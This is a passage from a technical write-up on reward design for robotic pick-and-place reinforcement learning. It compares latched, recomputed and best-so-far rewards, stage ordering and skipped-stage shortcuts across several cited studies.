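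Evidence on the trade-off in robotics is limited. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid, notes that most successful robot learning has used direct shaping rewards without the guarantee. Tan and colleagues got a more encouraging result by combining policy-invariant shaping with a learned progress model. Their robot's success rate rose from almost zero to 95% in about 150 real attempts, or roughly an hour, though much of the improvement probably came from the progress model.

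### Choosing a remedy

The remedies differ most in what they teach the arm to do after the can slips.

| Remedy | Reward for grasping again after a drop | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the bonus once per episode | None | Weak guidance for recovery; the reward needs a memory |
| Charge the bonus back on exit | Full bonus | The charge also applies to the final release |
| Use a potential | Full shaping reward | Failed episodes all have the same return |
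| End the episode on reversal | No second attempt | No practice at recovery; more resets |

Giving the bonus only once stops the loop completely. But if the arm drops the can, only the later stages reward picking it up again, and those rewards may be too far off to guide an arm that is still learning. The indicator also has to be latched, so the reward depends on earlier states as well as the current one.

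If the penalty for dropping the can is well below the bonus for grasping it, the arm still gains reward by repeatedly grasping and dropping it, but if the penalty is far above the bonus, the arm may avoid grasping. With a bonus of 1 and a penalty of 10, an arm that drops the can more than one time in ten loses reward on average by picking it up, unless holding it also earns reward. *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026) uses a drop penalty of 10 in its picking task and also ends the episode when a held object falls. Its reward includes a term of up to 8 for lifting, which helps make picking up the object worthwhile despite the risk of dropping it.

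A penalty for leaving a stage needs an exception for the release at the end of the task, or a finishing bonus large enough to offset the penalty. A potential-based reward needs no exception as long as the episode continues after the release, because a can in the bin has a higher potential than a can in the gripper.

Ending the episode after a mistake is easy to program, but the robot then gets no training on what happens next. *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* reports that robots can pick an object up again after dropping it while carrying it, provided such drops occur in training. The drawback of resets is less apparent in block stacking, because cubes from a fallen tower look much like the start of a new trial. With a real robot, a person or machine also has to put the objects back after each reset.

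For a simulated task with a reliable success test, a sensible first choice is a success reward plus a potential based on the stage number. The arm then gets credit for a second grasp after a real slip, but gains nothing by dropping the can on purpose. Resets are more useful when recovery is slow. Hundt and colleagues point out that a fallen tower wastes all the actions used to build it, while a failed first placement wastes only a few.

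## Remembering progress or recomputing it at each step

A reward program that gives a grasp bonus only once must record that the arm has already grasped the can. For every stage, the program can either test the current state at each step or let the arm keep credit it has already earned. The pseudocode shows both designs for a grasp, and a third rule that applies the second design to a continuous measure of progress.

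```
# Recomputed indicator
grasped = fingers_hold(can)

# Latched indicator (starts each episode as False)
grasped = grasped or fingers_hold(can)

# Best-so-far payment (best starts each episode at the initial progress)
reward = max(progress - best, 0)
best   = max(best, progress)
```

A recomputed indicator turns false when the can slips, while a latched one stays true until the episode ends. A best-so-far reward gives the arm only the amount by which its progress exceeds the previous maximum. If progress counts only whole stages, this is the same as giving each stage's entry bonus once.

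### One drop under three rules

Suppose the arm drops the can once on its way to the bin, and each event takes one step. The stages are numbered as before: in stage 1 the arm is at the can, in stage 2 it is holding the can, in stage 3 the can is off the table, and in stage 4 the can is in the bin. Under the first two rules, the arm earns a reward equal to the number of the highest stage whose indicator is true.

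| Step | Event | Recomputed | Latched | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches the can | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Grasps it | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Lifts it | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Drops it | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Reaches it again | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | Grasps it again | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | Lifts it again | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | Puts it in the bin | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | Total | 16 | 22 | 4 |

The totals are easier to interpret alongside those of two other arms. One never drops the can, holds it until step 7, and puts it in the bin at step 8. The other drops it at step 4 and makes no further attempt.

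| Behaviour over the eight steps | Recomputed | Latched | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never drops the can | 22 | 22 | 4 |
| Drops it and recovers | 16 | 22 | 4 |
| Drops it and gives up | 6 | 21 | 3 |

With recomputed indicators, the arm loses 6 points when it drops the can and gains 10 when it recovers. With latched indicators, it loses nothing for the drop and gains 1 for recovering. An arm that leaves the can on the table still collects 3 points at every step.

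The best-so-far rule gives no such continuing reward, but it helps equally little with recovery. Under both rules that track past progress, the arm gets its one extra point at step 8, when the can lands in the bin, so, as with any one-time bonus, it has little to guide it back to the can.

Rewarding only progress beyond the best so far removes the incentive to stall or repeat a cycle. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the highest progress in the episode minus the starting progress, whatever route the arm takes. Hovering adds nothing to this total, and neither does grasping the can a second time. Potential-based shaping also gives no net reward for loops, but it still rewards the arm for regaining lost progress.

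### How much risk the arm takes

Remembering progress also changes when the arm should attempt a difficult step. In the earlier example, the arm received 0.7 per step for holding a can over the bin. Lowering the can was worthwhile only if it succeeded more than 74% of the time, because the arm lost all later reward after a miss. If the 0.7 is latched, the arm keeps receiving it after a miss, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. The same is true of a best-so-far reward, because the arm earns nothing by waiting.

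Best-so-far rewards also remove a reason to be careful. Suppose an arm can carry the can to the bin slowly, in 80 steps with a 95% chance of success, or quickly, in 20 steps with a 60% chance, and a dropped can rolls out of reach. If the reward is recomputed at each step, the arm earns 3 per step while carrying and 4 per step forever after success, with γ = 0.99. Under the best-so-far rule, the arm can earn only one more point, for getting the can to the bin.

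| Rule | Slow carry | Quick carry | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputed | 336 | 251 | Slow |
| Latched | 343 | 349 | Quick |
| Best so far | 0.43 | 0.49 | Quick |

A quick, careless carry may be acceptable for a can in a simulator, but not for a glass. If breakage matters, a designer who uses a latch needs a separate penalty for drops.

A latch also makes detection errors permanent. The thrown can from earlier counted as lifted for five or six steps when the test was recomputed, but with a latch it counts as lifted for the rest of the episode. At 3 points per step, 900 remaining steps add 2,700 points. The best-so-far reward has a milder form of this problem. One false reading rewards the arm for progress it hasn't made, and the arm then gets no reward when it does make that progress. Requiring a reading to last for a minimum time before it sets the latch or raises the maximum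 prevents most of these errors.

### Why the learner has to see the memory

Like the first-grasp bonus, latched and best-so-far rewards are not Markovian, because they depend on earlier steps as well as the current state. When the can stands on the table with the open gripper around it, the latched rule gives the arm 3 points at that step if it has lifted the can before, and 1 if it has never grasped it. Under the best-so-far rule, the arm can earn only 1 more point in the first case, for the bin, and 3 in the second, for the grasp, the lift and the bin.

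A value function that receives only the state of the robot and the can must predict the same value for both cases. If the cases are equally common, the best prediction under the best-so-far rule is 2, ignoring discounting, which is 1 too high for the first case and 1 too low for the second. Good actions can then seem worse than they are in the first case, and poor actions can seem better than they are in the second.

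The damage can be worse with a replay buffer, a store of past experience that some algorithms reuse many times. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose half the stored grasps are first grasps, which earned 1, and half are repeats, which earned 0. Because the state doesn't record whether the can was grasped before, the algorithm learns that any grasp is worth about 0.5. An arm that already holds the can then appears to gain by letting go and grasping again, even though the second grasp earns nothing. The value estimates therefore still contain the reward cycle that the designer removed from the reward.

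More experience may not stabilize the estimate. If the arm starts looping, the buffer fills with worthless repeat grasps and the estimate falls. Once the looping stops, first grasps make up more of the buffer again and the estimate rises.

The fix is again to add the memory to the state. A replay buffer then has to store its value both before and after each step:

```
state      = [robot and object state, grasped_before, best_before]
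next_state = [robot and object state, grasped_after,  best_after]
```

Algorithms that relabel stored episodes with a new target must also replay each episode from its start to compute the running maximum for that target, because the closest distance to the old target does not apply to the new one.

The value function needs the memory most, because it predicts the reward. Whether the policy needs it depends on whether the best action differs between the two histories. If the best action after either one is to pick up a fallen can, the policy doesn't need the memory. But information about the stage may help the learner even when it isn't strictly needed. *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2021) found that DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action, failed to learn good policies in some very simple tasks unless it received a summary of the task's state, even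 when the observations already contained the same information.

### Latched flags in a pick-and-lift task

*Training a Robotic Arm Using MuJoCo and JAX on AMD Hardware* (Monti and Saeedi, 2026) gives code for a simulated arm that grasps and lifts a cube. A grasp flag turns on when both finger pads touch the cube and the gripper has closed beyond a threshold. The code takes the maximum of the flag's old and new values, so the flag stays on for the rest of the episode. A second flag works the same way and records that the arm has lifted the cube.

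The flags stay on once set because contact can disappear briefly during a grasp, which would otherwise make the reward jump up and down. They also switch off the approach rewards after the first grasp, so the arm can't keep collecting those rewards instead of lifting. The policy receives the touch, grasp and lift flags as inputs, so it can tell the phases apart without a network with memory.

The lift reward has a weight of 20 and follows this rule:

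lift = max(height progress × grasped, lifted)

Height progress runs from 0 at the cube's starting height to 1 at the target height. Once the lifted flag is on, the term equals 1 wherever the cube is. If the arm drops the cube at step 100 of a 250-step episode and the episode continues, this term adds another 150 × 20 = 3,000 points while the cube lies on the floor. A separate reward for holding the cube at the target height has a weight of only 6.

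If the arm drops the cube after grasping it but before fully lifting it, the rewards for moving towards the cube, touching it and closing the gripper have already switched off for good. The arm can earn the lift reward again only by raising the cube, and nothing rewards it for going back to the cube first.

The program could handle flickering contact without a permanent latch by clearing the grasp flag only after, say, ten consecutive steps without contact, which is 0.2 seconds in this task. A brief loss of contact would then leave the reward unchanged, but dropping the object would switch the approach rewards back on. As with a minimum duration, the learner's observations would need to include the step count.

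A paper's reward table can leave out which design the code uses. *GS-Playground* (2026), which presents a simulator for vision-based robot learning, lists a weight of 20 for closing the gripper and 8 for lifting the cube by at least 5 mm. It multiplies both terms by a "reach" indicator, but the table doesn't show whether the indicator is latched. If it is recomputed, the arm has to stay near the cube to earn either reward, whereas with a latched indicator the arm could approach the cube once, back away and earn up to 20 per step for closing its empty fingers. Anyone who reproduces such a reward needs the code or an explicit definition.

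Latched flags can also carry over from one episode to the next. Brax, a library for simulation and reinforcement learning, has a component that automatically restarts finished episodes. The documentation for Air Hockey Challenges, a set of robot air-hockey environments, warns that this component does not reset the `info` record, where those environments keep their memory. Monti and Saeedi keep their flags in a record of the same name, and their step function does extra bookkeeping when an episode restarts. If a lifted flag stayed on after the restart, the arm would earn 250 × 20 = 5,000 points in the next episode without touching the cube. A simple test is to end an episode with every flag on and check that all are off at the first step of the next.

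### Paying only for new progress

Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023), in *DexPBT*, trained a simulated four-fingered Allegro hand on a Kuka arm to pick up objects and bring them to a series of targets. These became known as the AllegroKuka tasks. Their reward combines best-so-far payments with a latched flag:

| Part | Reward | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Reduction in the closest hand-to-object distance so far | 50 |
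| Pick up | Current height, until the object has been 15 cm above the table | 20 |
| Picked | Single bonus on passing 15 cm | 300 |
| Move to target | Reduction in the closest object-to-target distance so far, once picked | 200 |
| Success | Single bonus on reaching the target | 1,000 |

If distances are in metres, closing a 60 cm gap between hand and object earns 30 points in total, however often the hand moves away and comes back. Holding an object just short of the target earns nothing more. Petrenko and colleagues give this as a reason for the design, because it stops the agent from staying near the goal to collect a proximity reward.

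The pick-up term is an exception, because the arm earns it at every step. Holding the object at 14.9 cm earns about 3 points per step, which adds up to 298 over time with the paper's initial discount factor of 0.99. Passing 15 cm earns 300 at once and makes the target and success rewards available, so lifting higher is still better.

The latched flag also prevents the pick-up and target terms from both applying from the start. If they did, the agent might slide the object to the table edge nearest the target and leave it there, because trying to pick it up would risk dropping it.

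This reward would give almost no guidance after a drop. The hand has already reached the object, so approaching it again earns nothing. If the object had already passed 15 cm, lifting it again also earns nothing until it gets closer to the target than it has been before. This hardly matters in these tasks, because a drop counts as a failure and ends the episode.

The design allows deliberate backtracking. In the largest experiment, the best agent sometimes put the object back on the table, rotated it, picked it up again and then took it to the target. This was slower but reduced the risk of a drop. The closest distance so far does not get worse when the object moves away, so the agent lost only time on the detour. With a per-step reward for lifting or closeness, it would have lost reward throughout the detour. That experiment was also the only one in which training found good solutions with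 a higher discount factor, which makes a delayed success worth more.

The agents receive the picked flag and both closest distances as inputs, along with the exact state of the robot and object. Their network also has its own memory, which Petrenko and colleagues include mainly with real robots in mind. For a real robot, they suggest giving the value function all the inputs during training and the policy only the measurable ones. Their experiments compare ways of training that all use this reward, so they show that best-so-far rewards can work in difficult tasks but not that they work better than the alternatives.

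*MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a collection of simulated robot-learning tasks, applies the same idea to the sum of all the smooth rewards in PickCubeCartesian, a task in which an arm picks up a small block. The smooth terms earn reward only when their sum exceeds its earlier maximum. Separate sparse rewards encourage lifting the block and bringing it close to the target. This design is meant to simplify tuning and give the sparse rewards more influence.

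The printed formula uses the same symbol for the reward at each step and for the quantity whose maximum it tracks. If the smooth terms add up to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 over three steps and then stay at 0.9, the rewards should be 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and then 0. Taken literally, the formula subtracts the largest earlier reward, which gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and then 0.3 at every further step, so the arm would again earn reward for standing still. The program therefore has to store the largest earlier sum, which also fits the paper's statement that the smooth terms only consider progress.

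The policy for this task has no memory and works from a single 64-by-64-pixel camera image. The running maximum is not among its described inputs. After ten minutes of training on one graphics card, the policy succeeded in all 12 trials on a real robot. The missing maximum probably did little harm because the task is short and ends at success. If the arm rarely moves backwards, its current progress is nearly always its best progress, so the image contains most of what the value function needs. The team also put white tape across the block's possible starting positions to help the policy judge how far it had lifted the block.

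### Remembering the target or the stage

A reward can also record progress by changing its target. In UniROS's *RX200 — Pick-and-Place*, documentation for a set of simulated and real robot tasks, an arm has to lift a 4 cm cube and take it to a goal. The smooth reward is the negative distance from the cube to the target, multiplied by a weight, plus a bonus at every step while the arm holds the cube. The target is first a point 15 cm above the cube's starting position, then switches to the final goal once the cube reaches that point.

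The target switch is latched but the grasp test is recomputed at each step, so dropping the cube removes the grasp bonus without switching the target back. Suppose the goal is on the table, 20 cm to the side of the cube's starting position. When the cube reaches the lift target, the target switches to the goal, and the cube's distance from its target jumps from almost 0 to 25 cm, measured diagonally. If the arm then drops the cube straight down, the distance shrinks to 20 cm, which improves the distance reward. With a small grasp bonus and a large distance weight, the arm could therefore earn more per step by dropping the cube than by holding it still.

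The lift target does not come back after the drop, so there is no separate reward for lifting the cube again, and the arm may push it to the goal instead. If the goal is well above the table, the distance reward still favours lifting. According to the documentation for a similar UniROS task, the observed direction and distance follow the current target, so the switch changes the policy's observations even without a separate flag.

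*Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum* tracks progress with a stored stage number that can go down only while a robot is picking up or releasing a box. Its four-legged robots, each with one arm, carry boxes alone or in pairs and must go through the stages in order. If a poor grasp lets the box slip during pickup, for example, the robot returns to stage 0 and earns the approach rewards again. Many training episodes ended in these early stages after such slips, and the robots learned to retry failed grasps and avoid unstable ones.

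The stage could not move backward, so it did not return to 0 if something knocked the box far from the goal after the robot had brought it there. The policy trained with the stage number sometimes failed to recover. A second policy, trained to imitate the first without receiving the stage number, could recognise the situation from its observations and start again. When people moved the box during a test on a real robot, the robot followed it, grasped it again and finished the delivery. A stage number that is wrong after a drop can therefore be worse for the policy than no stage number.

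The paper's "object drop" reward term rewards the robot for lowering the box once it is at the goal, rather than penalizing it for letting the box fall below an earlier height. The reward equals a maximum height minus the current height. If the maximum is the greatest height reached so far, a robot could increase this reward by first lifting the box higher than necessary. A fixed maximum would avoid that and require no memory.

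The paper also tested two ways of setting the rewards for completed stages, using a simpler task in which a gripper had to reach four points in turn. One version followed an earlier method that fixes the reward for a completed stage at its maximum, which amounts to a latched per-step reward. Training got stuck at stage 3 for about 3,000 iterations because the rewards from earlier stages were so large that the small initial rewards for the next stage had little effect. The other version set the rewards for completed stages to their minimum. Training never got past stage 1 because moving on meant giving up reward the robot had already learned to earn.

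On the full single-robot task, the version with latched maximum rewards succeeded in none of 500 simulated trials, while the paper's own method succeeded in 93.6%. Between episodes, that method raises the reward weights for the stage where the last episode ended and lowers the others. The result is a reason for caution about the size of latched rewards, but it doesn't show that every latch fails. In the can example, a constant 3 points per step doesn't change which action is best, but it can make one extra point hard for the value function to detect.

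### Choosing a rule

If drops are rare or end the episode, a latch or a best-so-far reward is usually safe, because the arm hardly ever needs guidance for a second attempt. The best-so-far reward works better for distances, since an arm that stops making progress gets no reward. A latched per-step reward has to be small compared with the reward for the next stage.

If drops are common and the robot has to recover, the rewards that lead it back to the object should use recomputed indicators. The designer can still latch the one-off bonuses. In the can example, the arm would then earn the grasp bonus only once, but the smooth reward for reaching would return whenever the arm was not holding the can. The reaching reward must stay below the reward for holding the can, or the arm could gain by letting go.

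If the learning algorithm can't receive the memory, recomputed indicators are the safest choice, especially with a replay buffer. If only the policy can't receive it, the value function can still use the memory during training, as long as the robot should do the same thing after a drop as on a first attempt.

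## Skipped stages: enforcing the order or allowing shortcuts

A stored stage number records how far the arm has got, but not necessarily how it got there. The arm may have skipped a stage, reaching a later stage's reward without passing through an earlier one. Whether that is a fault depends on what the robot has achieved by the end.

| What the skip achieves | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
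| Reward, but not the task | The arm pushes a cube up against the cube it should be stacked on, and earns the reward for holding it above | Correct the indicator or add a gate |
| The task, by another route | The robot opens a cabinet door by kicking it instead of pulling the handle | Allow it, unless the route matters |
| The task, but only in simulation or at a risk | The gripper lifts a block by one corner because the simulated friction is too high | Correct the simulator or limit the harmful effect |

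A designer who treats every skip as cheating will add conditions that also rule out good solutions.

### A reward for stages the arm never did

The staged reward of Lee and colleagues for RGB-stacking, the task of putting a red object on a blue one, shows how a skip can get into a carefully written formula. It has five stages, each with a score from 0 to 1. The highest stage that scores above 0.1 sets the reward:

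r = (k + R_k)/5

Here k is the number of that stage, counting from 0, and R_k is its score. The k in the formula gives the arm full credit for every lower stage, whether or not the arm has completed it.

| k | Stage | What raises the score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reach and grasp | Gripper close to the red object, then closing | Up to 0.2 |
| 1 | Lift | Height of the red object, multiplied by a score for closing the gripper | 0.22–0.4 |
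| 2 | Hover | Red object close to a point 4 cm above the blue one | 0.42–0.6 |
| 3 | Stack | Red object in position on the blue one (yes or no) | 0.8 |
| 4 | Leave | Gripper moving away from a finished stack | 0.82–1 |

As printed, the hover score has no condition on grasping or height. It depends only on d, the distance in metres between the red object's centre and the hover point:

R_hover = 1 − tanh²(10.9d), or 1 if d is below 0.01

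Suppose the arm pushes a red 4 cm cube along the floor until it touches a blue one. The red cube's centre is then 4 cm to the side of the hover point and 4 cm too low, so its distance d from that point is 5.7 cm. The hover score is 0.70 and the reward is (2 + 0.70)/5 = 0.54. An arm that has grasped the red cube and lifted it fully, but far from the blue one, gets only (1 + 1)/5 = 0.40.

The hover score is above 0.1 within about 16.7 cm of the hover point. The basket floor is only 25 cm wide, so two cubes placed at random would be that close in well over half of episodes. The arm would then earn at least 0.42 before it moved. It would earn nothing more for reaching the red cube or closing the gripper, because the hover stage overrides the reaching stage. A finished stack still earns more than pushing, but the reward would no longer guide the arm to the grasp it needs.

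The paper's example episode doesn't show this problem. The reward rises as the gripper approaches, closes and slightly lifts the object, and the hover score rises only after that. The printed formula would give this sequence only if the objects started more than about 16 cm apart, so the episode suggests that the reward has a condition missing from the formula, though one episode can't prove it.

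The code released for the task differs from the paper. Its hover score is zero unless the red object's centre is about 5 cm above the basket floor. A cube on the floor has its centre at 2 cm, so pushing it earns no hover reward. The code still doesn't require a grasp, and a 15 cm object standing on end meets the height condition without being lifted. The released version is a reimplementation that avoids the team's internal software, so it doesn't establish which formula the team used in training.

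The code also activates a stage at a score of 0.01 instead of 0.1, which extends the hover stage to about 27 cm, nearly the whole basket. Hovering starts at a height of 5 cm and the lift score at 5.5 cm, so the lift stage almost never sets the reward. Because of a sign error, the printed stacking formula gives the stacking reward when the red object is at least 3 cm below the blue one. The paper's description and the code both have the red object on top.

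A missing condition can have the same effect when software estimates the stage. When Yang and colleagues removed the part of their system that checks the physical state, the reward moved on to the next stage before the gripper held the object securely. The agent often moved an empty gripper to the target or dropped the object on the way. The researchers call this "stage leakage".

### Success by another route

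The description of ManiSkill's PickCube task requires a grasp, but the success test doesn't check for one, so an arm can succeed by pushing the cube to a goal near the table. If the goal's height is uniform over the 30 cm above the cube's resting position, about 8% of episodes (2.5/30) have a goal within 2.5 cm of that position, which is low enough for pushing to succeed.

PickCube's gate on the placing reward doesn't prevent the pushing shortcut, because any success earns the full reward of 5. Pushing is fine if the robot only has to deliver cubes, but in a grasping benchmark it can raise the success rate by up to 8 percentage points without any grasping. This matters most when success rates are low. The 1% success rate that Yang and colleagues got on PickCube with a success-only reward could in principle come entirely from pushes. A benchmark designer could require a grasp at some point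 in the episode or exclude the lowest goals.

In a similar case from the DrS experiments, a mobile robot with one arm had to open a cabinet door, with grasping the handle as the first stage. On single-door cabinets, the robot could skip the handle by kicking the side of the door, and agents readily learned this from a success-only reward. The team sensibly removed those cabinets from the benchmark, because a task that agents solve without any guidance can't be used to compare how well different staged rewards guide them. Kicking the door open may still be acceptable in some settings, such as a warehouse, though not on a glass-fronted cabinet in someone's home.

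### Skips that work only in simulation

The corner grasp is harder to detect because the simulated arm does finish the task. Lee and colleagues varied most physical properties by 10% either way during training but set the gripper's friction ranges by hand. A person steered the simulated robot at different friction settings, and the team chose ranges that prevented unrealistic grasps, such as lifting an object by its corner. Adding another grasp condition to the reward would have worked less well, because the simulator would still have allowed other grasps that fail on a real robot.

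A force limit ended the trial if the wrist sensor measured more than 2 newtons horizontally or 2.5 newtons vertically, and the learner then counted all later reward as zero. Every reward in the formula is zero or positive, so ending early could only reduce the arm's total reward. The limit still allows the arm to push, slide or tip objects gently.

Some training methods create such skips on purpose and then have to remove them. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first lets the simulated robot pass through the table so that it can grasp objects more easily. The robot may then learn to lift an object with its arm instead of its gripper, which causes trouble later in training. The method therefore adds a virtual table that starts up to 30 cm below the real surface and rises as the policy succeeds, until the two surfaces match.

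### Gates, strict sequences and penalties

A gate is the simplest way to enforce an order. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses a chain of gates for a servicing spacecraft that has to catch a tumbling object and stop its spin. The spacecraft earns reward for following the object with its arms only if its base is close enough, for contact only if its arms are following the object, and for stopping the spin only if the contact is centred. It therefore can't earn the reward for stopping the spin by nudging the object with the tip of an arm. The gates enforce this order without the program storing a stage number or declaring transitions.

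The approach reward in the same paper is highest at a safe standing distance from the object. A reward that kept rising as the distance shrank would have encouraged the spacecraft to drive into the object, while a simple threshold would have let it stay anywhere within the threshold distance.

Chained gates shrink later rewards if they are smooth scores instead of yes-or-no tests. Three gates at 0.8 each reduce the last reward to 0.8³, or 51% of its full value, so an imperfect but adequate approach roughly halves the reward for the actual goal. A gate based only on the current state also can't enforce "first hold the object, then let go", which requires memory because the grasp has ended by the time the later reward is due.

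In a strict sequence, the program stores the active stage, gives only that stage's reward, and advances when a completion condition holds. The arm can't collect the later reward until it has done the earlier stage, but the program can also fail to reward success. Suppose the arm knocks the can into the bin while the grasp stage is still active. To collect the remaining rewards, the arm has to take the can out of the bin, lift it and put it back. Checking for final success at every step, whatever the active stage, avoids this.

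If a completion condition is too loose, the program moves on before the arm is ready, and if it is too strict, the arm never gets to practise the next stage. Requiring the condition to hold for some time guards against moving on too early. Moving on after a time limit guards against getting stuck, but it makes the sequence less strict because the arm can advance without completing the stage. A program can also return to an earlier stage if the arm loses its progress.

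A penalty leaves the later reward available and charges for the skip. Its size is awkward to choose, because it depends on how good the robot already is. Suppose a can in the bin earns 10 points, and an arm can push it in with a 90% chance of success or grasp and carry it with a 50% chance. A penalty c on each successful push makes grasping the better choice if

0.9 × (10 − c) < 0.5 × 10

so c has to be above 4.4. Once the arm succeeds at grasping 90% of the time, any penalty is enough. The penalty therefore has to be largest early in training, when it is also most likely to discourage the arm from touching the can at all.

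Penalties are better suited to a different requirement, that the result of an earlier stage must last. *Humanoid Horizon* (2026) trains a humanoid to move several objects to their goals one after another. If the robot displaces the object it has just placed by more than a set tolerance, it earns zero reward for the rest of the episode. The robot can therefore carry objects in any way that doesn't undo its earlier work. During training, the rule checks only the most recently placed object. It doesn't directly protect the first object while the robot carries the third, so the final success test has to check them all. The rule also works only if the lost reward would have been positive. If the remaining steps carried a net penalty, the robot could escape it by displacing the object it had just placed.

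### Staged programs written by language models

Two systems from 2026 use strict sequences that a language model writes. Both keep the success test separate from the program, so the model can't make the task easier by redefining success.

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian et al., 2026) applies the idea to a humanoid that pushes, carries, tips and kicks boxes. Each program has up to three stages, each with a reward and a completion condition. A language model revises the stages and reward terms based on which success criteria failed and in which stage, while a numerical optimiser tunes the weights and thresholds. The robot's controller, which learned from recordings of people handling objects, stays fixed. A new reward selects and combines behaviour the controller already has, so testing a program needs no further training.

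| Program | Average success over eight task families |
|---|---|
| Written by a person, constants tuned | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt, constants tuned | 34.6% |
| Revised by the language model, one stage only | 44.7% |
| Revised by the language model, up to three stages | 86.5% |

The team removed five parts of the search one at a time, and multiple stages mattered most. This is good evidence for dividing a task into phases with this kind of controller. It is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because a policy can learn its own sequence of movements under one reward, whereas a single-stage program here has to get the whole sequence from a fixed controller with one reward formula.

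The stages in these programs are also coarser than the usual reach, grasp, lift and place. One program for putting a box on a table and letting go has only two. The first covers everything until the box is within about 20 cm of its target, and the second rewards release and stillness. The program enforces a strict order only at the release. Within the first stage, it multiplies the reward for height by a "contact" score for having a hand near the box, and the stored lessons from earlier tasks include a rule never to reward height alone. The contact score is still 0.61 when the hand is 10 cm away, so it is a soft gate on closeness rather than a test for a grasp.

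*SUN* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter design for robot arms that stack cubes, open drawers and hang cups. GPT-5.5 writes each program as a list of stages, and each stage as a set of geometric relations. To open a drawer, for example, the gripper must align with the handle, reach it, keep its orientation and move along the drawer's axis. The program advances only when all the relations in the active stage hold.

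Before any policy training, a planner tries to carry out the program in the simulator by repeatedly optimising short movements. The system accepts a program only if at least one attempt passes the separate success test and no attempt ends in a false completion, in which the program reports success but the attempt fails the test. Of 45 programs, 29 passed at first and 43 after repairs. Typical mistakes were reversing an axis direction and confusing parallel with perpendicular.

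The accepted program then supplies the training reward. The robot earns reward for exceeding its best progress so far within the stage, for advancing a stage, and for real success. It loses reward for a false completion and for large actions. The record of best progress resets at each new stage. The table gives average success over nine tasks.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from scratch with the staged reward | 0% |
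| Imitation of the planner, with the stage number as an input | 24.75% |
| The same imitation, improved with a success-only reward | 35.67% |
| The same imitation, improved with the staged reward | 82.03% |

The policies trained from scratch had 0% success. They often satisfied the orientation relations while moving away from the position they had to reach, and they stayed stuck in the early stages. Putting the stages in the correct order and giving each a smooth reward was not enough for the policies to find the behaviour. The staged reward helped a great deal once imitation had supplied a rough version of the behaviour, particularly on long tasks. On stacking three cubes, a 15-stage program, the success-only reward gave 0% success and the staged reward gave 87%.

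### What a fixed order gains and what it loses

The argument for a fixed order is partly that it helps exploration. An arm that has to discover grasping, lifting and placing on its own may never reach the final reward, and a fixed order gives it something to practise next. Wang and colleagues provide the best support, since the methods in their last two rows start from the same imitation policy and can correct it by the same amount. But they compare a staged reward with almost no guidance, so their results don't show whether a strict order works better than a loose one.

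A fixed order can also guide the robot toward a method that people already trust. If the planner or a person has safely opened the drawer by its handle, rewarding the same stages makes the robot likely to open it that way too. This matters most on real hardware, where an untested shortcut could damage the drawer.

The reason to allow shortcuts is that the designer doesn't know the best method for every object. In one RGB-stacking set, the blue object has sloping sides, and the robot may first have to turn it over. Agents learned to use the red object to do this, although no stage rewards it. The reward probably didn't prevent this because the detour lowers it only slightly. By the printed formula, a red object within 5.7 cm of the hover point earns at least 0.54 per step, compared with 0.6 for a perfect hover.

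A scripted controller that always reached, grasped, lifted, moved across, lowered and released succeeded 30% of the time on this set in simulation. A policy trained on the same set and released with the code succeeded 47% of the time. The script also didn't account for the objects' shapes and orientations, so its fixed order explains only part of the difference.

In a clearer case, Mao and colleagues used a standard reward for reaching, lifting and approaching a goal, with no term for pushing, and gave the robot objects it couldn't grasp where they lay. The robot learned to push an object to the table's edge and grasp it there. When walls blocked that route, it learned with the same reward to tip the object up and grasp it. A strict rule that the robot must grasp the object before moving it would have ruled out both solutions. However, the robot needed a lot of help to find them. Training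 used a lowered table and included a stage in which the policy could apply a virtual force directly to the object. The team gradually restricted this force.

Xu and colleagues also report that the humanoid, when asked to rotate a box in place, walked around the box while pulling it. Their human-written reward didn't produce this strategy. The system that did had explicit stages, so stages don't rule out unplanned methods if each stage can be completed in more than one way.

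The closest comparisons of strict and loose rewards both favour the loose version. Meta-World's agents did better after its designers replaced a fixed sequence of movements with conditions that could improve together, and the CausalWorld agent learned to place its top block after Wang removed the gates. But the Meta-World change also altered the scale of the reward, and Wang's change also altered its weights. None of the experiments here changes only how strictly the order is enforced, so the effect of strictness alone is still an open question.

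There are reasonable compromises between enforcing the order and allowing shortcuts. Designers can define a stage by a condition instead of a movement. *Grasp-Oriented Non-Prehensile Manipulation via Learning a Graspability Field* (2026) rewards the robot for getting an object into a position where it can be grasped, without specifying that position. The policy learned its own mixture of pushing, sliding and turning for different shapes. The guidance can also become less sequential as the robot improves. In *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, the stage weights shift during training until a robot has completed the last stage in five consecutive episodes, and then stay fixed. Yin and colleagues leave the order out of the reward and vary the starting states instead, which works if a program can generate enough of them.

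### Is the stage part of the goal or only a means?

To decide whether to allow a particular skip, the designer can imagine that the robot has reached the desired final state without completing the stage. If the result is acceptable, the stage was only a means of reaching that state. The reward can still guide the robot through the stage, but the success reward shouldn't depend on it.

| Task | Skipped stage | Part of the goal? | What to do |
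|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | Lifting | No | Reward any route to the bin |
| Put a glass on a shelf | Careful handling | Yes | Limit force and impact speed |
| Test whether an arm can grasp | Grasping | Yes | Require a grasp in the success test |
| Stack a block and leave it | Letting go | Yes | Require release and a stable stack |

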